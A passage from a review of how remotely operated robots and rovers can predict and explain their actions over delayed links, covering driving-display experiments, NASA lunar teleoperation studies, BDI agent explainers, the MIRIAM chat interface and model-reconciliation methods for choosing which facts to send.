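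Participants' comments help explain why the timing display, Network, did not work as well. To steer, they needed to know where the robot would end up. Network instead showed them when a key press would take effect, so they had to convert that time into a distance or an angle themselves. One participant used the practice drive to measure how far the robot turned for a full bar on the timeline. Another said the display made it clear what would happen but did not help them control the robot. With video alone, one driver imagined a "ghost car" ahead of the real one, similar to what the Path display drew.

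The Envelope display gave only a vague position. One participant used it to check whether the robot might hit a rock, and another ended up watching only the middle of the cone. The display may be more useful for deciding whether a drive is safe than for steering. The experiment couldn't test this, because the terrain kept participants from straying far off the route and the researchers did not measure accuracy separately.

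Keeping the delay constant may also have put Network at a disadvantage. If every command takes 2.56 seconds, a driver can learn the rhythm within a few minutes, and the timeline soon adds little. On a real link, where the delay varies, knowing whether a command has arrived could be more useful. Path, in contrast, benefited somewhat from the simulation, which gave it the robot's exact position. A real rover's position is an estimate, and a path calculated for perfect ground will be wrong if the wheels slip in sand. Cardinaels and colleagues suggest shortening the path, or fading its less reliable parts, when conditions make the prediction uncertain.

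Experienced operators might gain less from a predicted path because they have already learned to predict the robot's movements. But that skill may depend on the delay being familiar. Cardinaels and colleagues cite a study in which experienced operators needed extra time to adapt when the delay changed unexpectedly. Their own experiment did not measure trust or situation awareness.

### NASA's lunar driving studies

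NASA has tested people with more relevant backgrounds at longer delays. *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of a simulated vehicle near the Moon's south pole. The main aim was to find out whether an operator on Earth could drive it 6 kilometres in 24 hours.

In April 2023, eight engineers with experience in vehicle mobility or flight operations drove six short routes with no delay and again with a delay of 4 seconds. NASA's communications team then revised its estimate of the real delay to between 6 and 8 seconds, and a second study in August used those figures with only two drivers. They had about three hours of training for each delay, compared with about 15 minutes in April. Their navigation display also showed a "predictive circle" to help them judge where the vehicle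 could go.

| Round-trip delay | Drivers | Average speed, including stops | Distance covered during the delay at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 | 3.24 km/h | 0 m |
| 4 s | 8 | 2.56 km/h | 2.8 m |
| 6 s | 2 | 2.03 km/h | 3.4 m |
| 8 s | 2 | 1.76 km/h | 3.9 m |

The last column is the delay multiplied by the speed. Drivers slowed down as the delay grew, but the vehicle still travelled further between the picture and the earliest possible response. With an 8-second delay, the average speed was close to the 0.5 metres per second in the worked example above. Even at that speed, driving 6 kilometres would take less than three and a half hours, well within the 24 hours allowed.

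In April, the engineers were slower with the delay mainly because they stopped for longer, which fits the move-and-wait pattern. Excluding stops, they averaged 3.80 km/h without delay and 3.55 km/h with a 4-second delay, a difference that was not statistically significant. Litaker and colleagues say that speeds including stops were 12% higher without the delay, but their averages give about 27%.

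The four delays weren't tested under the same conditions. The August drivers had different routes, more training and better displays, and their drives included planned stops. With so few drives, the difference between 6 and 8 seconds may also be due to chance. The results therefore can't show how much each extra second of delay reduces speed, or whether the predictive circle helped.

They do show drivers making their own predictions. At every delay, drivers used the vehicle's fenders and the horizontal rails visible in the camera picture to judge where it would go among the rocks. At 6 and 8 seconds, they often set the cruise control to between 1 and 1.5 km/h. A constant speed makes it much easier to estimate the vehicle's current position from a delayed picture, although the drivers may have had other reasons for choosing it.

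Workload was significantly higher with a 4-second delay than with none. The drivers estimated that an operator would need at least 20 to 100 hours of training to do some remote driving tasks, and about a year to become fully proficient. The simulation left out the automatic hazard detection planned for the real vehicle, so the simulated vehicle made no decisions of its own. An operator of the real vehicle would also have to understand why it had stopped.

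### Gaps in the picture

A link can also add delay by updating the picture too rarely. If the screen refreshes every g seconds, the operator can't see an event that happens just after one update until the next. In the worst case, the operator's command then takes effect R + r + g after the event. With g at 2.5 seconds, the rover in the worked example could travel another 1.25 metres.

Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, tested gaps of 0 to 2.5 seconds between updates with 20 university students who directed simulated robots to push objects to a goal. As the gaps grew, participants took longer to finish and reported a higher mental load. They issued about as many commands but left more time between them, which suggests that people also wait when updates are intermittent. Two participants stopped their sessions at the longer intervals, and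 eleven said that 2.5 seconds was the limit of their patience.

The researchers then put the students into ten pairs and gave each person updates every 0.25 or every 2.25 seconds. Trust was highest when both partners had the faster updates and lowest when both had the slower ones. When the partners' update rates differed, the one with slower updates reported lower trust and a poorer understanding of what the robots were doing. The robots ran the same software in every condition, so a drop in trust may reflect the quality of the link. An operator who trusts a capable robot less because its pictures arrive late may step in unnecessarily.

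Unequal links also complicate explanations for a team. If one operator asks why a robot has stopped and the other has not yet seen it stop, a short answer may make sense only to the first. Stating when the event happened and attaching the relevant picture would help both. In the experiment, partners with unequal updates did not differ significantly in how well they understood each other's actions. They may have kept up by talking, since their communication with each other had no gaps.

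Patel and colleagues also studied a separate group of students and found that displaying the robots' current tasks and any faults increased trust and awareness but did not significantly improve scores. They tested those displays on a link without noticeable gaps, so it is unclear whether this information makes up for missing pictures.

### Is prediction more useful than explanation?

Showing drivers a line on the ground cut their time by almost a third, so designers might reasonably work on predictive displays first and leave explanations for later. The results for Network strengthen that argument. The timeline showed drivers that the robot had not turned yet because the command was still on its way. They rated their understanding at 2.5 out of 5 with the timeline, against 1.2 with video alone, but drove no faster. Accurate information about a cause can be of little use if the operator still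 has to work out what to do about it.

The argument is convincing for direct driving with a delay of a few seconds. Operators already know why they chose a movement, and reading an explanation would add to r while the robot kept moving.

The argument is weaker when the robot chooses its own movements. None of these experiments gave one group of operators a prediction and another a reason for an autonomous robot's decision, so they can't show which is better in that case. Predicting an autonomous robot's movements is also harder. The Path display needed only the driver's key presses and a simple model of the robot, whereas predicting a rover's detour requires knowing about rocks that may not have appeared in its camera images yet. Cardinaels and colleagues note that operators can lose trust in a display when its predictions don't match what happens.

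A forecast sent before the drive can include reasons. "If there is a rock higher than 20 centimetres on the direct route, the rover will go around it to the left and arrive with less charge" is both a prediction and an explanation. This forecast lets the planner object before the rover leaves and recognise the detour when the results come back.

After a drive, comparing the predicted path with the actual one can show that something went wrong, but not what. Suppose two rovers both stop three metres short of their goals. One lost track of its position on featureless sand, and the other stopped because a wheel motor was drawing too much current. The gap is the same, but the first rover's planner should choose ground with more visible features the next day, while the second rover's planner should probably not schedule a drive until engineers have checked the wheel.

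## What parts does a robot need in order to explain itself?

Two rovers that stop three metres short of their goals for different reasons look the same on a map. To find out why each one stopped, an operator needs software that records the reason and can use that record to answer questions. Luckcuck and colleagues designed a system that does this, using the waste-store rover as their example, but did not build it.

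### The Central Executive

The design places a Central Executive between the robot's sensors and its actuators, the parts that turn the wheels or move an arm. The Central Executive contains two programs, an agent that chooses what the robot does and an Explainer that answers questions about those choices. A decision passes through the Central Executive in five steps.

1. A sensor takes a reading, and the sensor's own software converts it into a form the agent can use.
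2. The agent stores the result as a belief, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B".
3. The new belief triggers one of the plans that engineers wrote before the mission.
4. The agent sends the plan's instructions to the actuators, and follows the plan until new information triggers another.
5. The Explainer stores the reading, the belief, the chosen plan and what triggered it.

All data that the robot's components exchange must pass through the Central Executive or be copied to it at the same time. Allowing copies keeps the Central Executive from becoming a bottleneck. The Explainer can't explain something it has no record of. For example, if a switch in the rover's bumper cuts power to the wheels directly, the Explainer can't explain why the rover stopped unless the switch also sends a signal to the Central Executive.

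Luckcuck and colleagues have the agent reason with explicit rules and use machine learning only for narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. The Explainer could therefore report that the rover turned back because of an obstacle, but might be unable to explain why the vision software mistook a shadow for one. They suggest sending a picture of the supposed obstacle to the operator, who could then catch that kind of mistake.

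### Beliefs, goals and plans

This design uses a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

Each plan has three parts: a trigger τ (the event that makes the agent consider the plan), a guard γ (the conditions that must hold) and a body β (the steps to carry out). Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) write this as (τ, γ, β) in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. The agent adopts the plan when an event matches τ and its beliefs B make γ true (B ⊨ γ).

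A working example comes from Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*. They programmed a BDI agent, without an Explainer, to inspect 12 waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. Its main plans were roughly these:

| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal of inspecting a waypoint | No belief that radiation is orange or red; not heading for the exit; coordinates known | Note the destination and drive there |
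| Report that a drive succeeded | Was heading for a waypoint, and there is a next one | Inspect, note that the waypoint is done, set the goal of inspecting the next |
| New belief that radiation is orange or red | Not already heading for the exit | Note the exit as destination and drive there |
| Report that a drive failed | Was heading somewhere | Print "Failure" |

The sensor software classed radiation readings as orange from 120 and red from 250. If an operator asks why the rover left early, an explainer can take most of the answer from the third row: the radiation reading had reached orange, and the rover was not already leaving.

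The fourth row provides much less information for an explanation. The agent receives a code meaning that the drive failed, and prints a word. It has no belief about whether something blocked the way or a wheel jammed, so an explainer couldn't recover the reason from the agent's records. The navigation software would have to send the cause along with the code.

The guard in the first row has a subtler problem. It requires only that the agent has no belief in dangerous radiation, which is also true if the sensor has failed and sent nothing. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a search robot, written in the same programming language, Gwendolen, that relies on a similar convention. An explainer that translated the rover's guard as "because the radiation was safe" would claim too much. "Because the rover had no report of dangerous radiation"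 is accurate, and might lead the operator to check the sensor.

### Explaining a detour

When the operator asks why the waste-store rover went to Waypoint C instead of B, the Explainer works backwards through its records. It finds the plan that included the move to C and when the agent chose it. It then finds that the agent changed plans because it believed there was an obstacle on the way to B, and identifies the reading that produced this belief. The agent gave up on B because of the rule against collisions.

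*The “why did you do that?” button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype that works backwards in this way for Gwendolen agents. The prototype logs key events, such as a new belief, a choice of plan or an action, and can reconstruct the agent's complete state from them. Storing that state at every step would slow the program down. A user can ask why the agent did something, believed something or had a particular goal. The answer goes back only as far as the reason for choosing the plan, but the user can click on a belief to see where it came from. For each application, someone has to write a dictionary that turns program terms into English phrases.

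Koeman and colleagues tried the prototype on a program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig and chooses its route based on the wind and the acceptable risk. The program's developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to the experts who operate such drones. No operators tested the explanations, and the prototype couldn't answer "why not" questions.

A log can also hold far more than an operator wants to read. Wang and colleagues described surprising actions by a kitchen robot to 33 volunteers from universities, who rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the circumstances behind the decision averaged 4.38, long lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and the overall goal alone averaged 1.59. The volunteers weren't supervising a robot or dealing with a delay, but the ratings suggest that it would help to record which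 conditions determined each choice, so that the Explainer can report those instead of everything the agent believed at the time.

### Trying out a forbidden order

The log doesn't contain an answer to the inspector's question about Waypoint X, because the agent never made that decision. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run", in which the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction "go to Waypoint X". The agent finds that it can't carry out the matching plan, and the Explainer uses the result to answer that X is too close to a drum.

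Engineers would probably have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle so the Explainer could start it on request and see what blocked the plan. As a precedent, Luckcuck and colleagues cite *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), in which an agent runs a copy of its own reasoning to assess the ethical consequences of its actions.

A dry run must stop after checking the plan's guard and before starting its body. Otherwise, if a programming mistake had left out the distance rule, nothing would block the plan, and the agent would drive up to the drum. A dry run must also leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. The inspection program in the table notes its destination before it sets off, and if that note remained after a dry run, the Explainer might later report a journey the rover never made.

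Operators would also benefit from a single reply listing every reason an order can't be carried out. Suppose X is too close to a drum and a fallen pipe lies across the route. If the evaluation stops at the first failed condition, the operator learns about the drum, picks a point a little further from it, and only then learns about the pipe. Each new attempt takes another R + r, which for a planner of Mars drives means another day.

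### What checking the agent can prove

Luckcuck and colleagues chose a BDI agent partly because engineers can check its decisions before the robot goes into service. Engineers can check Gwendolen programs with a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It explores every possible run of the actual program, whereas many model checkers explore every possible behaviour of a simplified model.

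The engineers first write down a property that should always hold. One property for the simulated inspection rover, slightly simplified, was:

□((B going(4) ∧ B arrived ∧ ¬B danger) ⇒ ◇B going(5))

Here B means "the agent believes", □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Whenever the agent believes that it was heading for waypoint 4 and has arrived, and does not believe there is dangerous radiation, it will eventually believe that it is heading for waypoint 5.

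A proof of this kind can miss an error if the property is too loose. Another property required the rover to eventually carry out an inspection after reaching a waypoint, but the inspection command didn't include the waypoint's number, so a program that skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5 would have passed. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues noticed this and added a check that the agent would come to believe it had done the inspection.

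That belief could still be false, because the program adds it after sending the command, regardless of what the sensor did. The agent's belief about its position can also be false. In 47 simulated drives, the rover stopped an average of 21 centimetres from its target, and 43 centimetres away in the worst case, although the navigation software had a tolerance of 25. An agent that relied on that software could report that it was at Waypoint D when it was nearly half a metre away, which matters when the rover is close to a drum.

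Engineers are extending this kind of checking to realistic tasks. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF to check a BDI agent that acts as a safety function for a robot on routine inspections at a British nuclear site. But even if an agent is proved to decide correctly, an Explainer may still describe its decisions incorrectly. For example, the operator would be misled if the phrase dictionary rendered an orange radiation warning as "safe".

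### MIRIAM, a working interface

*Explain Yourself* describes MIRIAM, a chat interface for autonomous vehicles that, unlike the Central Executive, has been built. It runs alongside SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial display for underwater missions. Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) present it in *MIRIAM* as an aid to operators' mental models and training.

MIRIAM's explanations come from an expert's commentary, not from the vehicle's own decision software. The expert watched videos of missions on SeeTrack and said aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it did. The developers turned this commentary into a decision tree, with general reasons near the top and more detailed ones below.

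When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's status and history. At first it may find that the vehicle is either getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. It labels its confidence in each reason as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low. Links to underwater vehicles carry little data and often fail, so MIRIAM adds to its knowledge as data arrives. Once the vehicle has reached the survey area, the GPS fix is the only possible reason left.

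The wording comes from fixed templates. Customers in the armed forces and the energy industry prefer set phrases to the more varied wording of statistical text generation.

Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) cite an earlier study in which adding MIRIAM to a graphical display improved operators' situation awareness. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested three styles of explanation to find out how much information MIRIAM should give. The 21 participants, who included operators and engineers, all worked on software for underwater vehicles, and seven saw each style. They watched three videos of missions with the questions and answers already in the chat, and controlled nothing themselves.

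| Average rating | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (percentage scale) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Explanations worth reading (1 to 7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1 to 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |

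The styles differed significantly only on the two ratings of understanding, where explanations that gave several brief reasons scored higher than both other styles. The participants already knew these vehicles well, so the extra detail may have been redundant or even tiring.

In one video, the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. This confused the single-reason group most, perhaps because MIRIAM's answers seemed inconsistent. But that group's ratings of how well they understood how the vehicles worked rose over the three videos and ended higher than any other group's. Giving a single reason might therefore teach people more over several missions, even if it confuses them on one.

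The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the vehicle, but nobody tested whether they could predict its behaviour better. The averages pool three ratings from each of only seven people, so a statistical test that treats the ratings as independent overstates the strength of the evidence.

### Does an explanation have to give the real reason?

The speak-aloud method can explain almost any control software, including a neural network, because the developers never have to look inside it. *Explain Yourself* also claims that the explanations should suit the way operators already think, because the expert and the operators belong to the same group of users.

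The method's reliance on the expert is also its weakness. If a software fault makes the vehicle surface for a reason the expert never came across, the tree can still give getting a GPS fix as the reason, and an operator who shares the expert's assumptions has little cause to doubt it. The confidence labels don't help, because they rank only the reasons in the tree.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that explanations from social robots, which share spaces with people, should match how the robot actually reached its decision, and not merely be plausible. The explanation should cover what caused the action, what purpose it served and which norms constrained it.

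A robot may drop an object because its gripper failed or because it mistakenly registered an order to let go. These failures look alike but need different repairs. Norms can matter as much as causes. If a robot with a low battery stays still because a child is blocking its charging station, an explanation that omits the child suggests that the robot simply failed to recharge.

Arnold and colleagues borrow a comparison from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out the height of a flagpole from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Likewise, an expert can link a robot's upward spiral to a GPS fix, and be right nearly every time, without knowing what in the software produced the spiral.

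The waste-store rover's records would meet all three demands. The cause of the detour was the reading that suggested an obstacle, the purpose was to collect radiation readings, and the norm was the rule against collisions.

Arnold and colleagues concede that for some shared tasks, being able to predict a robot may matter more than having an explanation. MIRIAM's tree may well be adequate for an operator who wants to know roughly when a vehicle will resurface. The correct cause matters more to an operator looking for a fault, because a wrong one could lead them to repair the wrong part.

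Access to the robot's records matters even more when a large language model writes the explanation, because it can phrase a convincing answer to any question. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the relevant logs can produce plausible language that has nothing to do with what happened. Such a model could replace MIRIAM's templates for wording explanations, but the reasons would still have to come from the robot's records.

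### On the robot or with the operator?

Luckcuck and colleagues put the Explainer next to the agent, inside the Central Executive, and don't discuss how a slow link would affect its answers. MIRIAM works from whatever data has reached the operator's side. The job could also be split between the two ends. The robot would keep its full records and send short summaries of its decisions, and software at the operator's end would answer from the summaries and request any missing details from the robot.

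The comparison below is an analysis of how the delays add up, which none of the studies above measured. R is again the round-trip delay, and d₁ is the time a signal takes from robot to operator.

| Position of the explainer | Time to answer | Completeness | Age of the information on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | R, plus the time to compute and transmit the answer | Everything the robot has recorded | d₁, plus the time to compute and transmit |
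| At the operator's end | Computing time only | Only what the robot has sent | d₁, plus the time since the last update |
| Split | Computing time for questions the summaries cover, otherwise as on the robot | Summaries at once, the rest on request | Depends on which part answers |

If a signal takes 5 seconds each way, an explainer on the robot needs at least 10 seconds to answer the operator, but its information is little more than 5 seconds old when it arrives. An explainer at the operator's end can answer immediately, but if the last update arrived two minutes ago, its account of what the robot is doing is more than two minutes out of date.

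Delay matters more for some questions than for others. The reason a robot took a detour this morning will be the same this afternoon, though later data may make it clearer. An answer about what the robot is doing now, or what it can't do, may be out of date within seconds. Every answer should therefore include the time its data was recorded.

Dry runs are the hardest to place. A copy of the agent at the operator's end could evaluate "go to Waypoint X" at once, even between contacts, but it would use the beliefs the rover last sent and would need the same version of the plans as the rover. A dry run on the rover would use current beliefs, but these could change before the operator's order arrived. Either way, the rover has to check the guard again when it receives the real order.

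An explainer on the robot also uses power and processor time that driving needs, and it is lost if the robot is lost. Luckcuck and colleagues compare their design to a proposed "ethical black box", a kind of flight recorder for robots. Investigators can usually retrieve a flight recorder after a crash, but for a vehicle that has sunk or a rover in a highly radioactive room, they may only have the summaries it has already sent.

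Several teams have built the communication side of a split design, but they used it to share sensor or status data rather than explanations. *RAFCON* (2016) describes a rover at SpaceBotCamp, a contest to find two objects on rough ground and assemble them on a hilltop. The link had a constant two-second delay and two complete blackouts, and most of the time nobody could send the rover anything. Operators could subscribe to its state machine, the network of more than 750 steps that controlled its behaviour, so a navigation specialist could follow the driving while a vision specialist followed the object detection. They could see which step the rover had reached, but to explain why it was there, the rover would also have had to send the condition that led to that step.

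Robots can also hold back bulky data until someone requests it. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes robots in an underground exploration contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The robots sent laser scans and elevation maps "on demand" because such data uses much of the link's capacity and the human supervisor rarely needed it continuously.

In another DARPA contest, the team described in *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) placed an extra computer on the robot's side of the slow link. The wireless connection from the robot to this field computer was unreliable but had no data limit, while the link from the field computer to the operators was reliable but limited. The field computer could store the robot's data and pass it on to the operators over the slow link. A lander could do the same for a planetary rover, keeping the full decision records and answering detailed questions even while a hill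 blocked the rover's signal.

### How much to send

A decision record can be very small. This one, for the waste-store rover, fits easily into 200 bytes:

*10:14:32, near A. Obstacle between A and B. Dropped B, chose C. Rule: no collisions. Picture 88.*

A link of 10 kilobits per second carries fifty 200-byte records (80,000 bits) in 8 seconds. A single 1-megabyte image (8 million bits) takes 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes. Neither figure includes the signal's travel time.

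Sending one image therefore takes as long as sending 5,000 records. With a split design, the operator can read about the obstacle within seconds and then decide whether picture 88 is worth a 13-minute wait. A reduced 20-kilobyte version would take 16 seconds and might be enough to tell a pipe from a shadow.

The order in which the rover sends data also matters. If it sends data strictly in turn, a record created just after an image starts to transmit has to wait up to 800 seconds, even if the record shows that the rover is stuck. The rover can avoid this by sending the image in small pieces and sending any new records before the next piece.

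Summaries save capacity by leaving things out, and engineers have to choose what to omit before they know what operators will ask. The robot therefore has to store whatever its summaries omit. A Mars rover that doesn't send the scores of its rejected paths would have to keep them after sending the day's report, because the planners can't ask about a turn until they have read about it.

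## How is an explanation computed from a plan or a learned controller?

A robot's decision records may hold thousands of entries, but an operator who asks why it took a detour needs perhaps two of them. Software can find the relevant entries by comparing the operator's beliefs with the robot's information, or by searching for the conditions that ruled out the plan the operator wanted. If the robot learned its behaviour from examples, its records may not contain reasons, and the software has to infer them from how the controller responds to different inputs.

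### Finding the facts the operator lacks

Researchers at Arizona State University treat explanation as "model reconciliation". A model is everything used to make a plan, such as the map, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The robot plans with one model, and the operator predicts its behaviour with another. The robot explains its plan by giving the operator facts that correct or complete the operator's model.

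Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give an exact test of whether those facts are enough. Let π be the robot's plan, H the operator's model and E the set of facts in the explanation. C(π, H + E) is the cost of the robot's plan in the operator's corrected model, and C*(H + E) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The explanation is complete if:

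C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

A set of facts is a complete explanation if an operator who knows them can't find a better plan than the robot's. The smallest such set is a minimally complete explanation.

Suppose a robot has to cross a damaged building. The operator's map was drawn before the damage and shows three open routes. The direct route takes 10 minutes, the west route 12 and the east route 14. The robot goes east, because rubble blocks the direct route and the floor of the west route is unsafe.

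| What the operator learns | Best route in the operator's model | Does it match the robot's? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Direct, 10 minutes | No |
| The direct route is blocked | West, 12 minutes | No |
| The west route is unsafe | Direct, 10 minutes | No |
| Both facts | East, 14 minutes | Yes |

The explanation "the direct route is blocked" is true, and the robot would otherwise have taken that route. But an operator who knows only this would expect the robot to go west. If the west route took 15 minutes instead of 12, the same explanation would be complete, and a minimal explanation would leave out the unsafe floor. It would justify this trip, but the operator might later send another robot across that floor.

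Chakraborti and colleagues compare minimal explanations with two alternatives. The robot could send every difference between the two models, including a collapsed staircase that no route uses. Or it could send only the differences that concern its own plan, such as an open door on the east route that the operator's map shows as closed. This second explanation would show that the plan can work, but not that it is the best one.

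A minimal explanation can also stop being complete when the operator learns something else. Suppose the damage opened a passage to the north that takes 11 minutes but is too low for this robot. The operator doesn't know about the passage, so the robot doesn't need to mention it. The next day, a smaller robot uses the passage and explains its route. The operator now has reason to doubt the first robot's trip east. A "monotonic" explanation includes enough facts to stay complete whatever the operator learns later. To give one here, the first robot would also have had to state its height limit.

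### What a missing fact costs

With the 10-second delay and 8-second decision used earlier, a follow-up question about the west route would take 18 seconds. Sending the second fact with the first might add only about 2.2 seconds, with 0.16 seconds to transmit a 200-byte record at 10 kilobits per second and 2 seconds for the operator to read it.

On those figures, the robot should include the fact if there is more than a 12% chance that the operator would otherwise ask for it (2.16 divided by 18). If contact is possible only once per Martian day, the threshold falls to about 1 in 41,000.

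Instead of asking for an explanation, the operator may order the robot to go west. If the robot checks the order against its own map, it can refuse, and the operator loses the time taken by one exchange of messages; otherwise it drives onto the unsafe floor.

If the operator asks "Why not the direct route?", the robot can answer fully by saying that the route is blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an explanation can be shorter when the robot knows which alternative the operator is asking about. Over a slow link, though, the robot should probably also mention the west route, since the operator is likely to ask about it next.

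### Does the operator reason the way the software assumes?

All these calculations require the robot to know what the operator believes. Chakraborti and colleagues made this easy by giving the software the operator's map. A remote robot could list the messages it has sent and those the operator's equipment has confirmed receiving. The list would not show whether the operator had read a message or had learned about the west floor from somebody else. If the robot wrongly assumes that the operator knows about the floor, it will send the incomplete answer.

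The calculations also assume that the operator can find the optimal plan. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this in two mock search-and-rescue studies on maps, without a real robot, trained operators or a delay. In the first, 22 people explained a robot's route to an imaginary teammate with an out-of-date map. Those who could write as much as they liked mostly sent all the differences between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most participants produced minimally complete explanations.

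In the second study, 27 people each played a commander outside the building and judged whether the robot's route was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. But participants also asked for one about a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best on their own map. Heavy penalties for mistakes encouraged caution, and people can't always tell at a glance which route is best. An explanation can therefore pass the mathematical test and still leave an operator unsure.

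The robot can avoid some explanations by doing what the operator expects, but its plans are then less efficient. In the same study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 facts to explain. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16, while compromise plans averaged 8.5 and needed one fact. The averages cover different sets of trials, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off. In the example above, the robot can't do what the operator expects because it can't drive through the rubble.

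After a drive, the operator can work out some facts unaided. If the robot arrives through a corridor that the operator thought was blocked, the corridor must have been open, as some participants in the first study assumed. But the operator can't learn anything about the west floor from seeing the robot arrive from the east. A report written after the drive can therefore often leave out obstacles that turned out not to exist, but it still has to cover the routes the robot rejected.

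### Putting the facts in order

The order of the facts may affect how easily an operator follows them. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives the example of a friend who says her car is ready for a shopping trip and the rain will stop soon, and only then adds that the shops are closed for a holiday. The paper's method searches for an order that avoids such sudden reversals.

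After adding each fact to the operator's model, the software computes the best plan in that model. It uses the change from the previous plan as a measure of mental effort, and chooses the order of facts with the lowest total. One version of the measure squares each change in plan cost, which penalises large changes.

In the route example, an operator who learns about the rubble first expects the journey to take 12 minutes instead of 10, and then 14 after learning about the floor. The effort is 2² + 2² = 8. An operator who learns about the floor first still expects 10 minutes, and then 14 after learning about the rubble. The effort in this order is 0² + 4² = 16, so the software would mention the rubble first.

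Zhang and Zakershahrak also propose measuring how much the plan changes, which can give the opposite answer. Mentioning the rubble first makes the operator change routes twice, from direct to west and then from west to east, while mentioning the floor first requires only one change, from direct to east. Only an experiment with people could show which measure is closer to real effort, and Zhang and Zakershahrak left that for later work.

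The squared-cost version was tested on two standard planning problems about a rover, with ten runs of each. On the first, its explanations had an average effort score of 83, compared with 97 for the shortest explanations, and contained almost the same number of facts. The search took 160 seconds on average instead of 34. On the second problem, the scores were almost identical, at 33.5 and 33.9.

The mathematics also contains a mistake. The search can guarantee the best order only if it never overestimates the remaining effort, but its estimate, half the square of the remaining difference in cost, can be too high. With three equal steps of one minute left, the difference is 3 and the estimate is 4.5, but the true effort is 3. The search may therefore miss the best order for explanations with three or more facts.

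### Spreading the facts over the drive

A robot can give each fact when it becomes relevant, instead of giving them all before setting off. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) calls this online explanation.

Suppose the west and east routes both begin with the robot backing out of the main corridor. Before backing out, the robot only needs to tell the operator that rubble blocks the direct route, because that is enough for the operator to expect the move. It can mention the unsafe floor when it reaches the fork between the two routes.

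Zakershahrak and colleagues built three versions. The first requires the whole plan up to each point to match what the operator would now expect, so that a later fact doesn't make an earlier action look wrong. The second checks only the next action, on the assumption that a busy operator won't look back. The third works like the first, but accepts the robot's actions if they fit any of several equally good plans.

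To test the three versions, the researchers recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants supervised a simulated rover that collected samples and took photographs. They had to mark which of its 30 actions were questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. The instructions deliberately left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera before each picture. The researchers also included two random actions among the 30.

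The comparison groups received a minimally complete explanation, either all at once before the start or in pieces at random moments. There was no communication delay.

| How participants received the explanation | Accuracy | Actions marked as questionable |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, before the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In pieces, at random moments | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Online, matching the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
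| Online, matching the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Online, matching any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The online groups did significantly better than the other two and reported a lower workload. The group that received the pieces at random did worst, so the benefit probably came from giving each fact at the right time, not just from splitting up the explanation.

The result is less clear for catching real faults. Zakershahrak and colleagues kept only 94 of the 150 responses, after dropping people who failed to identify the planted actions. If accuracy means the share of all 30 actions that participants judged correctly, the table implies that they caught about 1.7 of the two planted actions when they received everything at the start, and about 1.5 with online explanations. The online groups' higher accuracy would then come entirely from raising fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms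 would save operators time on needless questions, but this doesn't show that operators would notice more mistakes.

Spreading the facts out also gives a remote operator less notice. Suppose engineers have inspected the west floor since the robot last updated its map, and have found it safe. An operator who hears about the floor at the start has several minutes to correct the robot. If the robot mentions the floor only at the fork, the correction arrives 18 seconds later. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot will by then be 9 metres down the east route.

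Nobody watches a Mars rover's drive live, so software on Earth could use the same method in a replay to show each fact just before the action it explains.

### Why an activity is missing from the schedule

Perseverance's science planners may need to know why the rover won't do an activity they requested. They list the activities they want, and a JPL program named Copilot schedules each one and adds the heating and computer wake-ups it needs. Copilot leaves out any activity it can't find a valid time for. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that finds out why an activity couldn't be scheduled.

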